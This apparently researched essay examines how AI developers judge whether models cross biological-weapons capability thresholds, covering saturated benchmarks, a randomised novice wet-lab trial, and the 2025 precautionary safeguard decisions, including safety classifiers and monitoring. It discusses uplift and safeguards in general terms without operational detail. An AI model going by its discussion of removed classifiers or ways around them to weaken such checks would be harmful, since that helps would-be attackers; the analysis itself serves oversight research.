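Righetti's point rests on the difference between necessary and sufficient conditions. A condition is necessary for an outcome if the outcome cannot happen without it, and sufficient if it guarantees the outcome. Being able to explain a laboratory procedure is close to necessary for coaching a novice through it, but it isn't sufficient, because the novice may still spoil the experiment.

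If every model above the threshold would pass a test, then a model that fails it is not above the threshold. Concluding that a model is above the threshold because it passed is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, since models below the threshold may pass too. As the earlier calculations showed, a pass can still be evidence that a model is above the threshold, but it is not proof.

Whether an ability is necessary also depends on who is using the model. A novice may be unable to make progress without help troubleshooting, whereas a trained microbiologist could troubleshoot alone and use the model for something else. A model's failure on a test of whether it can help novices is therefore weak evidence that it is safe in the hands of experts.

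Arithmetic gives some support to the view that the later obstacles matter. Suppose an attack has four stages, and a novice working alone has a 20% chance of completing the first, which is writing a workable plan, and a 10% chance of completing each of the other three. If the chances are independent, the novice's overall chance of success is one in 5,000. A model that raises the chance of writing a workable plan to 80%, but doesn't help with the other stages, raises the overall chance to one in 1,250. The model could therefore do extremely well on a test of planning even though an attack carried out with its help would almost always fail.

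But the model has also quadrupled the chance of success, from one in 5,000 to one in 1,250. Google states its CBRN threshold in terms of added expected harm, which depends on how many people might try, how likely each attempt is to work, and how much damage a success would do. If a successful attack could kill a great many people, quadrupling its chance may be a severe increase in expected harm. Someone who thinks the model is below the threshold therefore has to argue that the remaining obstacles keep the added harm small, not just that they exist.

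Researchers can measure how well one kind of test predicts another. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes that evaluators check whether results on a proxy task predict results on similar tasks before drawing conclusions about dangerous ones. It gives an example of an adequate standard, which is that the proxy explains more than a quarter of the variation in performance on the similar tasks. A proxy could meet this modest standard and still leave most of the variation unexplained, so a high score on it would leave a lot of uncertainty about the real activity.

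### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on the gap between written tests and laboratory work comes from the randomised laboratory trial mentioned earlier, which Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran in the summer of 2025. Righetti was one of the trial's two senior authors. By then, according to his reflections on the trial for METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Nobody knew whether a novice could use that expertise to get results in a laboratory.

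For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including o3. The companies' safety classifiers, which would normally block some biological questions, were off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models before learning their group assignment.

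The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus. The organisers told them the goals but not the methods, so participants had to find suitable protocols and choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

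The main outcome was completing the three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to distinguish from chance.

AI seems to have helped more with the earlier steps. In the AI group, 68.8% of participants completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also finished the task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

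So few people finished the core tasks that the main comparison could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with AI. Given the rates they saw in the internet group, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues therefore did a further analysis that pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made a participant about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a small reduction in success as well as more than a doubling. Under the model, the probability that AI helped at all is about 86%. This analysis deserves less weight than the main comparison because they chose it after seeing the results, but it makes better use of the data.

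*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on this trial and another published the same month, contrasts the laboratory result with a larger effect on written biology tasks, where novices' accuracy improved roughly fourfold. The two trials used different people and tasks, so the comparison is loose, but it supports the claim that a model can do extremely well on written tests without making novices much better at laboratory work.

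Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. Experts usually write the questions in biology benchmarks, with technical terms that a novice wouldn't know to use. An expert can also spot a wrong answer and ask a better follow-up question, which a novice often can't. Some participants made little use of what the models offered, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits the idea that techniques such as keeping cells sterile are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

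Even a clear success in this trial would not have shown that a novice could carry out an attack, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, split the workflow into separate tasks and simplified some of them. On the other hand, a determined attacker might spend more than eight weeks learning to use the models, or combine them with specialised biological tools. Righetti warns for reasons like these that trials may underestimate how much a model can help people in the real world.

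### Why the trial says less about later models

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) used the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks to test whether novices failed because they lacked practical skill, which better AI would not quickly fix. They concentrated on the DNA assembly task, where participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection. This step takes place entirely on a computer, so the models should have been good at it.

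In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had asked for the right ones, but only 12 completed the task. That suggested most of them had failed in the lab work. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many had requested several pieces of DNA, of which only some were correct. In their final attempts, only 33 people used the right pieces, and four of those used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded. The 12 who did were 41% of that group, compared with 21% of the original 56.

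The 29 were probably more capable or careful than the rest, so 41% may overstate how well the others would have done with better advice. Rodriguez and colleagues present it as an upper figure. Still, much of the difficulty came from choosing the wrong pieces, and a better model could help with that choice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that the 2025 models made, and cope better with badly worded questions. They expect a new trial could find more uplift.

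This also means that some of the gap between written tests and laboratory work reflected the limits of the written tests people had built, rather than of written tests in general. A benchmark that asked models to choose the right DNA from a collection, in response to the kind of question a novice would type, might have revealed the problem without laboratory work.

Others doubt that inexperience was ever much of a barrier. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, and that biosecurity specialists risk relying too heavily on people lacking those skills. The low completion rates in the Active Site trial suggest that such work is not easy for a beginner with eight weeks and no teacher, but they are much weaker evidence about someone who has already spent a year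 in a laboratory.

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that internal studies by the UK AI Security Institute found that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have access to a model. This is compatible with the trial, in which some novices succeeded with AI and about as many succeeded without it. To show uplift, a study has to find that more people succeed with the model than without it.

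Nobody has yet published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial for the UK institute with 157 participants, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The trial concerns cyberattacks by people with limited skills, so it cannot update the biology results.

Trials will tend to lag behind models as long as they take months to run. Righetti notes that four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was under way, and the paper appeared almost six months after the last session. The delay is even longer in medicine. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) reports that the median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months earlier. A developer that saturates its biology tests in late 2026 can cite the Active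 Site trial as evidence that high scores need not bring large uplift, but not as a measurement of its own model.

### Three meanings of "inconclusive"

Both doubts about a full score are reasonable, and the Active Site trial supports the doubt that written ability is enough. But people use "inconclusive" for at least three different conclusions.

The strongest version of the argument is that saturation is no evidence that the model has crossed the threshold. That would be true only in special cases, for example if the whole answer key had leaked into every model's training data. The argument shows only that some models below the threshold could get a full score. In the earlier example, half of the models below the threshold did, and saturation still raised the probability that the model had crossed it from 10% to 18%.

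The more modest claim that saturation is weak evidence of dangerous capability is often right, but how weak depends on the test. A perfect score on knowledge questions that nearly every recent model passes is very weak evidence. If a model gets a perfect score on a long exercise that closely resembles the dangerous activity, with no sign of cheating, that could be strong evidence, though not proof.

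The remaining meaning of "inconclusive" is that the evidence is not enough for a particular decision. An 18% probability is too low for a developer to announce that its model has reached the threshold, but it may justify delaying a release by two weeks for further tests, or restricting the model's most sensitive functions to vetted customers. Whether the evidence is sufficient depends on the burden the decision imposes and what happens if it is wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that studies of harmful uplift should reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm.

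How conclusive the Active Site trial is depends on how large an uplift would be dangerous. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold uplift as an example of an effect large enough to be a safety concern. The interval for the pooled estimate had an upper limit of 2.62, so the trial is decent evidence that mid-2025 models did not give novices a fivefold advantage on typical tasks of this kind. If a twofold advantage would be dangerous, the result settles very little, because the interval includes two.

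How much uplift is worrying depends partly on a judgement about how laboratory success translates into attacks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. On that estimate, an uplift well below fivefold might still raise the risk noticeably. Righetti reports that the 2025 result surprised most of the experts and forecasters, and that several lowered their estimates of current risk somewhat. Those who did so evidently considered the trial at least partly informative.

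### From "not shown dangerous" to "shown safe"

The most serious misuse of the argument is to conclude that a model is safe because its score does not show that it is dangerous. By the same reasoning, a model that nobody had tested would be safe. A developer may be right that its tests are only proxies, that real attacks involve many further obstacles, and that nothing has shown the model to be above the threshold, but these points do not show that the model is safe.

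To say that the model is below the threshold, the developer needs evidence that would be unlikely if the model were above it. A full score isn't such evidence, because a model above the threshold would probably get one. Doubts about whether the test measures enough are reasons to be unsure that the model has crossed the threshold, but they don't make the full score evidence that it hasn't.

The same mistake is common with trials. Readers can easily take "no significant difference" to mean "no difference", and could conclude from the Active Site result that AI does not help novices in the laboratory. The trial cannot support that claim, because it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Vaccaro and colleagues instead recommend equivalence testing, in which researchers decide beforehand how large an effect would matter and then check whether the data exclude effects of that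 size or larger. A null result is evidence of safety only if the data exclude those effects, and it does not rule out smaller ones.

METR avoided this mistake with GPT-5.6 Sol. It based its conclusion that the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement on evidence about the model's capability, not on the failure of its own measurement. This evidence consisted of other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in capabilities, which suggested that the model was not far beyond its competitors. Outsiders can dispute how strong the evidence is, particularly since some of it came from OpenAI under a non-disclosure agreement.

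A developer can check whether it is making the mistake by asking what it would have done if the model had failed. Suppose it would have released the model with ordinary safeguards, because the failure showed that the model lacked the capability. If it does the same after a full score, because the result is inconclusive, then the test made no difference to the decision. That may be defensible if the developer has other evidence that the model is below the threshold. Otherwise, it is still acting on the conclusion of the inability argument without the failed test that would have supported it.

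## What developers said in 2025 when tests could no longer rule a threshold out

Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released a model without determining whether it had reached the company's threshold for helping people make biological weapons. Each company applied stronger safeguards as a precaution.

To explain why they could not rule a threshold out, Anthropic pointed to Claude Opus 4's large improvement over its predecessor, OpenAI to a small improvement over models that were already close to the threshold, and Google DeepMind to the judgement of experts who had probed the model. Saturated tests are a common explanation, but the companies' own documents mostly give these other reasons, and the models were well short of full marks on many of the tests.

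### Claude Opus 4 and the trial of weapons planning

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 describes seven kinds of biological test for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The ASL-3 threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons is about whether a model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds. Anthropic measured that help against what people could do with the tools available in 2023.

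The test that most closely matched the threshold's wording was a trial in which participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Each group had eight to ten people and up to two days. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

Uplift in this trial was the average score with Claude divided by the average score without it. According to Anthropic's threat analysis, an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and an uplift of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. The control group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic reported uplifts of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4.

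Opus 4 was therefore inside the acceptable range. Anthropic nevertheless called the result "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3".

The uncertainty in the results supports this caution. The groups were small, and Anthropic reported the control group's average as 25%, plus or minus 13 percentage points. If that average had been 20%, Opus 4's uplift would have been 3.15, above the lower bound. Sonnet 4 would have exceeded the same bound only if the control group had averaged less than 15%.

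The trial could rule ASL-3 out or leave it open, but it could hardly have ruled it in. The control group averaged 25%, so even perfect plans from everyone in the Opus 4 group would have given an uplift of only 4, below the upper bound of 5. Anthropic also gave an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If that means the difference between the two averages, it was also out of reach, because the largest possible difference was 0.75.

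Every participant also made critical failures, and Anthropic considered a written exercise a much weaker proxy than one involving real materials and laboratory skills. Still, few companies had anything comparable. *Human uplift trials* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's July tally of seven developers, listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic.

### The other evidence on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic set marks for five other biological tests, and Opus 4's results were mixed:

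| Test | Mark | Result for Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks, best of five attempts | Below 50% rules ASL-3 out, above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72% |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above the mark |
| Questions on bioweapons knowledge | Match or beat experts on 27 of 33 | Beat them on 17 |
| Designing DNA that evades screening by suppliers | A workable design that evades several screening methods | No design both worked and evaded screening |
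| Four sets of laboratory questions | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

The only one of these tests that Anthropic called saturated was the set of virology questions with images. Anthropic used the word because even the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the human average. This is a looser meaning of "saturated" than a score near the maximum. In its tests of AI research ability, Anthropic also called a data-cleaning task saturated, although Opus 4 had succeeded in only 15 of 46 trials. That was above the 20% success rate set as the threshold, so the task could no longer rule the capability out, but a better model could still have scored far higher.

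Anthropic used judgment in applying its marks. Opus 4 scored 83% on the first virology task, above the mark for ruling ASL-3 in, but Anthropic concluded only that the virology results increased its concern. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the two virology tasks, which put it in the middle zone, where Anthropic's rules called for more evaluation. Anthropic still ruled ASL-3 out for Sonnet 4 because the model's gains elsewhere were modest and Deloitte's experts found it similar to Sonnet 3.7.

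Those experts had also spent three days questioning the models about weapons development. They reported that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the process, though both new models still made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

Anthropic concluded that "we cannot clearly rule out ASL-3 risks for Claude Opus 4". Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published with the model, attributes this to Opus 4's "clearly superior performance" over Sonnet 3.7 on key tests. It also reports that some outside testers thought Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried before.

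Anthropic's decision to apply the safeguards partly predated the final scores. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, it decided to use enhanced protections for its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to have the protections ready before it needed them and to start improving them in practice. The release of Opus 4 under ASL-3 is therefore weaker evidence about the model than it might seem.

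Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* questioned whether the tests supported the decision. The score of 17 out of 33 on weapons knowledge and the critical failures in every plan would not have supported a finding that Opus 4 had reached the threshold. But Anthropic's policy at the time required the stronger protections unless a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, which was hard to show with an uplift of 2.53 against a bound of 2.8.

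The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that monitor users' requests and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of content. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outside researchers to report ways around the classifiers, and let vetted customers apply for exemptions. It protected the model's weights with more than 100 security controls. These included limits on how fast data could leave its systems, which would slow a thief because the weights are a very large file.

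### Ruling out the next level in the same release

Anthropic left ASL-3 open for Opus 4 but ruled out ASL-4, the level concerned with help to state programmes. Anthropic based this on three kinds of evidence:

- On "creative biology" questions about engineering harmless organisms, Opus 4 averaged 0.45 and Sonnet 3.7 averaged 0.41, a difference within the margin of error.
- On six computational tasks related to designing and analysing pathogens, all the models clearly scored below the rule-out mark on four. On the other two, a substantial share of the outputs passed the lower mark.
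- An expert in bioengineering and biosecurity spent two days with versions of the model that did not refuse requests. The expert found some uplift in at least one place, but judged Opus 4 about as capable as Sonnet 3.7.

Anthropic compared Opus 4 with Sonnet 3.7 for both levels. On the ASL-3 tests, Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had judged to be below the threshold, so that earlier judgement did not apply to Opus 4. On the ASL-4 tests, the two models did about the same. Anthropic considered Sonnet 3.7 far below the ASL-4 threshold, so Opus 4 was probably far below it too.

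The second inference depends on the judgement about Sonnet 3.7. The creative biology questions did little to support that judgement, because the people who wrote them expected human experts to score only about 10%, and both models had already far exceeded that. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody knew what score would count as passing. It also worried that a model could cross a threshold unnoticed through a series of small gains, so it treated the result as only weak evidence.

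The computational tasks were better evidence, because the models failed most of them. Some of the high scores on the remaining two may also have overstated the models' ability, since Anthropic found that the models could sometimes get answers from published papers instead of working them out. Overall, the case for ruling out ASL-4 was reasonable, but it included no human trial, and Anthropic called its work on what ASL-4 threats would look like preliminary.

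### ChatGPT agent and a series of small gains

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks. Under OpenAI's framework, a model has High capability in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI said in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it would treat the model as High, but added that "we do not have definitive evidence that this model could meaningfully help a novice".

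ChatGPT agent had room to improve on most of the biological tests. On 108 questions about fixing faulty laboratory protocols, it scored higher than any earlier model but below the median expert's 42%. On questions about practical knowledge that is hard to find in print, it beat 80% of the individual experts but did not beat the experts' consensus answers, 80% of which were right. On 350 virology troubleshooting questions, it did no better than earlier models. All the models, including the much older GPT-4o, beat the human average of 40% on those questions.

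SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found clearer gains on tasks where ChatGPT agent could search many sources. The model correctly answered four of ten very hard biology questions that depended on finding obscure papers, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier o3. It also got a perfect score on a DNA design task in nearly every run. But it failed on 15 hard virology questions chosen because o3 usually failed them.

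In the system card, OpenAI described two tests as saturated or relatively saturated. One measured whether the model refused forbidden requests, and the other was a set of 18 coding questions from job interviews. Neither tested biological capability, so neither could have been the reason OpenAI treated the model as High in biology.

OpenAI's stated reason was an incremental improvement over models that were "already on the cusp" of High. It argued that recent gains might each look minor but could together carry a model across the threshold. This argument addresses a weakness in comparing each model only with the one before it. Suppose a threshold is 12 points above a model that a developer has judged safe, and each new model improves by 3 points. If the developer treats every 3-point gain as too small to matter, it will reach the threshold after four releases without noticing.

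The case for precaution depends more on the claim that earlier models were "already on the cusp" of High capability than on the lack of definitive evidence about ChatGPT agent. OpenAI also had no definitive evidence that its oldest chatbots could help a novice make a weapon, so the lack of such evidence does not distinguish ChatGPT agent from a much weaker model.

Seven of the experts OpenAI consulted spent three to five hours each with a version of the model that did not refuse requests, and rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience, but that novices would still need practical skills and good judgement, because the model's mistakes could set back even semi-experienced people by months.

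### What OpenAI's safeguards and novice quiz covered

OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse help with biological weapons and to avoid detailed, actionable answers on research that could also serve a weapons programme. A fast classifier checked all traffic for biology content and passed what it found to a slower reasoning model, which determined whether the user could see the answer. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught 96% of biology content, and the reasoning model caught 84% of the dangerous content in a deliberately difficult test set. OpenAI also banned suspicious accounts and patched seven general attacks that the UK AI Security Institute had found.

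As one check on these safeguards, OpenAI gave people with science backgrounds outside biology two one-hour quizzes about making dangerous biological agents. On the abrin quiz, participants with ChatGPT agent averaged 50.5%, compared with 44.7% for those without it. On the anthrax quiz, the averages were 36.9% with the agent and 37.8% without it.

OpenAI tested whether the effect was larger than 0.6 standard deviations, its definition of a large effect, and got p-values of 0.95 and 0.99. Testing instead whether the effect was smaller than that would give p-values of about 0.05 and 0.01, so the results are fairly good evidence against a large effect in these quizzes.

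The quiz scores are much weaker evidence about the model's capability, because participants used a pre-release version of the product with safeguards in place. A capable model that refused to help would have produced similar scores. OpenAI therefore cited the quizzes as reassurance about the released product and continued to treat the underlying model as High.

### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and expert judgement

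Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, in force in the summer of 2025, called for tests of any model that might have exceptionally greater capabilities than earlier ones. Google DeepMind put Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in that category and ran its full set of tests. The threshold at issue was CBRN Uplift Level 1, which a model reaches if it significantly helps a low-resourced actor with scientific protocols, making the actor substantially more able to cause mass casualties than without generative AI.

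Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the model scored higher than its predecessors on every multiple-choice benchmark in biology and chemistry. Google DeepMind considered the knowledge these questions covered necessary but not sufficient for causing harm. Experts found the model's answers to open-ended questions more detailed and sometimes more accurate than before, but it did not consistently get past all the key obstacles.

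The main evidence came from 15 experts, eight from the company and seven from outside, who worked through specific attack scenarios. They estimated how much more likely a motivated attacker would be to succeed with the model and how much time it would save. Their estimates of an attacker's chances without the model varied, but they thought the model gave substantial uplift over web searches at some stages. Google DeepMind gave this exercise and the model's general capabilities as the primary reasons for concluding that the model had reached the alert threshold.

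Google DeepMind wanted further study of whether the model had reached the Critical Capability Level, and wrote that "we cannot rule out" that it had. Outside testers' interim results were mixed, since the model gave some actionable help but also made mistakes that only an expert would notice.

Deep Think solved 73 of 76 easy hacking challenges and all 13 medium ones, but only three of the 13 hard ones. Like Gemini 2.5 Pro before it, the model was at the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks, but Google DeepMind concluded that it had not reached the Critical Capability Level because it still struggled with the challenges most like real attacks. Without those challenges in the test set, Google DeepMind would not have had this reason to rule the level out.

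To counter CBRN misuse, Google DeepMind added measures to block dangerous answers, automated monitoring with human review of flagged conversations, and the ability to disable abusive accounts. The company's existing protection for the model's weights met the standard its framework recommended for this level. An internal council reviewed the safety case for these measures before launch.

### What each conclusion rested on

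A developer may be unable to rule out a threshold because its tests are saturated, because a score is close to a mark, because the model has improved on one judged safe, or because experts think it gives real help. The three companies relied on different combinations of these reasons:

| Model | Threshold left open | Developer's wording | Main grounds | Role of saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | ASL-3 for CBRN weapons | "cannot clearly rule out" | Large gain over Sonnet 3.7, an uplift close to the lower bound, and expert testing | Minor: one virology test that Sonnet 3.7 had already passed |
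| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | High biological and chemical capability | no "definitive evidence" that it could help a novice | Small gain over models "already on the cusp" | Not a stated reason |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | CBRN Uplift Level 1 | "cannot rule out" | Experts' estimates of uplift, and general capabilities | Not a stated reason |

A developer's grounds for not ruling a threshold out determine what could settle the question. Anthropic could have repeated its planning trial with more people to find out whether the uplift was really below 2.8. Google DeepMind could have asked its experts to examine the stages of an attack where they had found the most uplift.

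Saturation still had an indirect effect. Tests such as the virology troubleshooting questions no longer gave developers easy reassurance, so they had to rely more on small trials and experts' opinions, which are harder to interpret than a model's failing score.

Press reports tended to present the precaution as a finding. Fortune (2025) wrote that OpenAI's classification meant ChatGPT agent could give novices meaningful assistance, but OpenAI said it lacked definitive evidence of this. The Decoder reported that Deep Think had "crossed a critical threshold in some risk areas", although the model had reached only the alert threshold. Both mistakes are easy to make because a company applies much the same safeguards whether it presumes or has determined that a threshold has been crossed.

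### What happened to the provisional findings

Anthropic said it would keep evaluating Opus 4 and might remove the ASL-3 protections if the model proved to be below the threshold. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* explains that a new model needed new threshold tests only if six months of improvements had accumulated or if it was notably more capable on automated tests, which Anthropic equated with at least a fourfold increase in effective computing power. The next release, Opus 4.1, met neither condition, so Anthropic ran only voluntary automated tests.

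When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it treated the reasoning version as High in biology and chemistry, but again said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice.

Google DeepMind continued to distinguish the alert threshold from the Critical Capability Level in cybersecurity. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a third-party summary, reports that this later model had also reached the cyber alert threshold but not the Critical Capability Level. This cyber result is not evidence about whether Deep Think had reached the CBRN level.

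None of the three companies appears to have publicly and clearly confirmed or withdrawn its 2025 finding, though there could be a statement in a later technical document. They had little commercial reason to revisit the findings once newer models needed the same safeguards, because settling the status of the older models would have changed very little.

In February 2026, OpenAI extended its precautionary approach to a second domain, cybersecurity, by treating the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex as High. It was the first OpenAI launch treated as High in that domain. Seven months earlier, OpenAI had placed ChatGPT agent below High, after the model failed to complete either of two simulated network attacks without part of the solution.

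## The argument for presuming the threshold is crossed

In 2025, three developers applied stronger safeguards to models that they had not shown to need them. The reasoning behind that choice runs roughly as follows:

1. The developer can no longer show that the model is below the threshold.
2. If the model is above the threshold and the developer treats it as below, the harm could far exceed the cost of safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary.
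3. So the developer should apply the safeguards until it can rule out that the model has crossed the threshold.

The conclusion is to act as if the model has crossed the threshold, without claiming that it has or even that it probably has. Similarly, a hospital may isolate a patient with a suspicious rash before the test results come back, without having made a diagnosis.

The argument doesn't account, though, for how likely the model is to be above the threshold. A developer that can't show its model is below the threshold might think there is a 2% chance that the model is above it, or a 90% chance. Safeguards that make sense at 90% may not make sense at 2%, so the argument also needs a way to weigh the probability against the downsides of the safeguards.

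### When a presumption is worth its cost

Let $p$ be the probability that the model is above the threshold, $H$ the harm that the safeguards would avert if it is, and $C$ the cost of the safeguards. On average, the safeguards are worth having when

$$p \times H > C$$

or, put another way, when $p$ is greater than $C/H$, the break-even probability.

In an earlier example, a full score left an 18% chance that a model was above the threshold. Suppose content filters cost 1 unit and would avert 20 units of harm if the model is above the threshold. Their expected benefit is 0.18 × 20 = 3.6 units, well over their cost, so the developer should use them. If halting the model's development would avert the same harm but cost 10 units, the expected benefit would still be 3.6 units, so the halt wouldn't be worth it.

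| Measure | Cost | Harm averted if the model is above | Break-even probability | Worth it at 18%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content filters | 1 | 20 | 5% | Yes |
| Release to vetted customers only | 4 | 20 | 20% | Not quite |
| Halt | 10 | 20 | 50% | No |

The units are invented, but they show that whether the developer should presume the model has crossed the threshold depends on what the presumption would require, since the same evidence can justify filters without justifying a halt.

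$H$ is the harm that a measure would prevent, which may be much less than the harm the model could do. If attackers get around the filters half the time, the filters avert 10 units instead of 20, and their break-even probability doubles to 10%. A halt by one company also prevents less harm if attackers can switch to a competitor's model. It might then avert only 5 units, and at a cost of 10 it would not be worthwhile even if the developer were certain that its model was above the threshold.

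Larger harms strengthen the case for halting. If a halt would avert 200 units of harm, the break-even probability falls to 5%, so a developer whose estimate is 18% should halt. Two people can therefore agree on the test result and the probability but disagree about halting, because one is thinking of a serious attack and the other of human extinction.

The rule helps explain why developers have been more willing to presume the threshold is crossed when the result is filters than when it is a halt. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it reported that it had put its ASL-3 safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost. It doubted it could do the same at higher levels, and cited a RAND report that called the security needed against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

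Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, was blunter in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He thought Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability of models crossing the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect models against state-backed attackers in that time except by pausing development, potentially for years, or by restricting deployment so much that the effect would be similar. He also thought a pause by Anthropic alone would be a bad idea, because the rest of the industry would not follow. In the rule's terms, he was claiming that $C$ was very high and $H$ was low.

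He may be right, but a developer is not a neutral judge of these quantities, because it pays most of the cost of safeguards while other people would suffer most of the harm. If it counted only a tenth of the harm, the filters in the example would appear to avert 2 units instead of 20, and it would decline to use them at 18%. This is one reason people argue about who should have to prove what, and to whom.

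### Who bears the burden of proof

The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive, so it matters most when tests can no longer settle the question. Miotti and Wasil (2023) objected in *Taking control* that the first company policies let development continue until auditors show that a model already has dangerous capabilities. In other high-risk industries, companies have to show that their activities are safe. For example, the US nuclear regulator's safety goals limit the extra cancer risk for people living near a reactor to 0.1%.

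Miotti and Wasil wanted governments to prohibit AI development above a certain amount of computing power unless the developer provided affirmative evidence of safety. This might include evidence that a model cannot autonomously deceive people, or that getting around its safeguards would cost an attacker more than, say, $100,000. But they conceded that AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety. Until experts do, the rule would in practice ban the models it covers. People who weigh that ban against the risk of extinction may find it acceptable, while others may find it far too strict.

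*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, gives a different reason for putting the burden on developers. It cites Judge Weeramantry's dissenting opinion in a 1995 case that New Zealand brought over French nuclear tests. He thought it logical to reverse the burden of proof when the party creating a threat of irreversible damage holds most of the information about it. AI developers hold a lot of information that outsiders lack, such as internal test results and known ways around the safeguards. The argument is weaker once the top tier is saturated, because the developer doesn't know how capable its model is either. But the developer still has the best access to the model and decides how much to spend on finding out.

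Other proposals try to stop developers from deciding for themselves whether their models are safe enough. *Affirmative safety* (2024) would have regulators set the acceptable level of risk and require developers to show that they stay below it. Developers could use evidence about the model and about their organisation, such as its security practices and its ability to respond to emergencies. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also puts this responsibility on developers, but warns that governments would have to build the expertise to check their claims.

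In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) contrast Miotti and Wasil's view with that of Luca Righetti, who assumes that policymakers will need proof that a model is dangerous before they intervene. The two positions are compatible, because Righetti is predicting what would persuade governments to act, while Miotti and Wasil are arguing about what the rule should be.

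### Burdens of proof in legislation

The wording of a law can determine what a developer may do after its model saturates the available tests. An early draft of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor eventually vetoed, called for a "positive safety determination" that ruled out hazardous capabilities (*Safety Cases*, 2024). A developer whose model had saturated every available test would have struggled to make that determination. A later version, quoted in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, required developers to assess whether a model was reasonably capable of causing critical harm and to take reasonable care to prevent it. Under that wording, an unsure developer could add safeguards and proceed.

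The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI takes another approach. Under its safety and security chapter, developers should include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for uncertainty, including the chance that testers failed to bring out everything the model can do or that the model will improve after the assessment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the chapter as giving concrete form to the relevant parts of the EU's AI Act.

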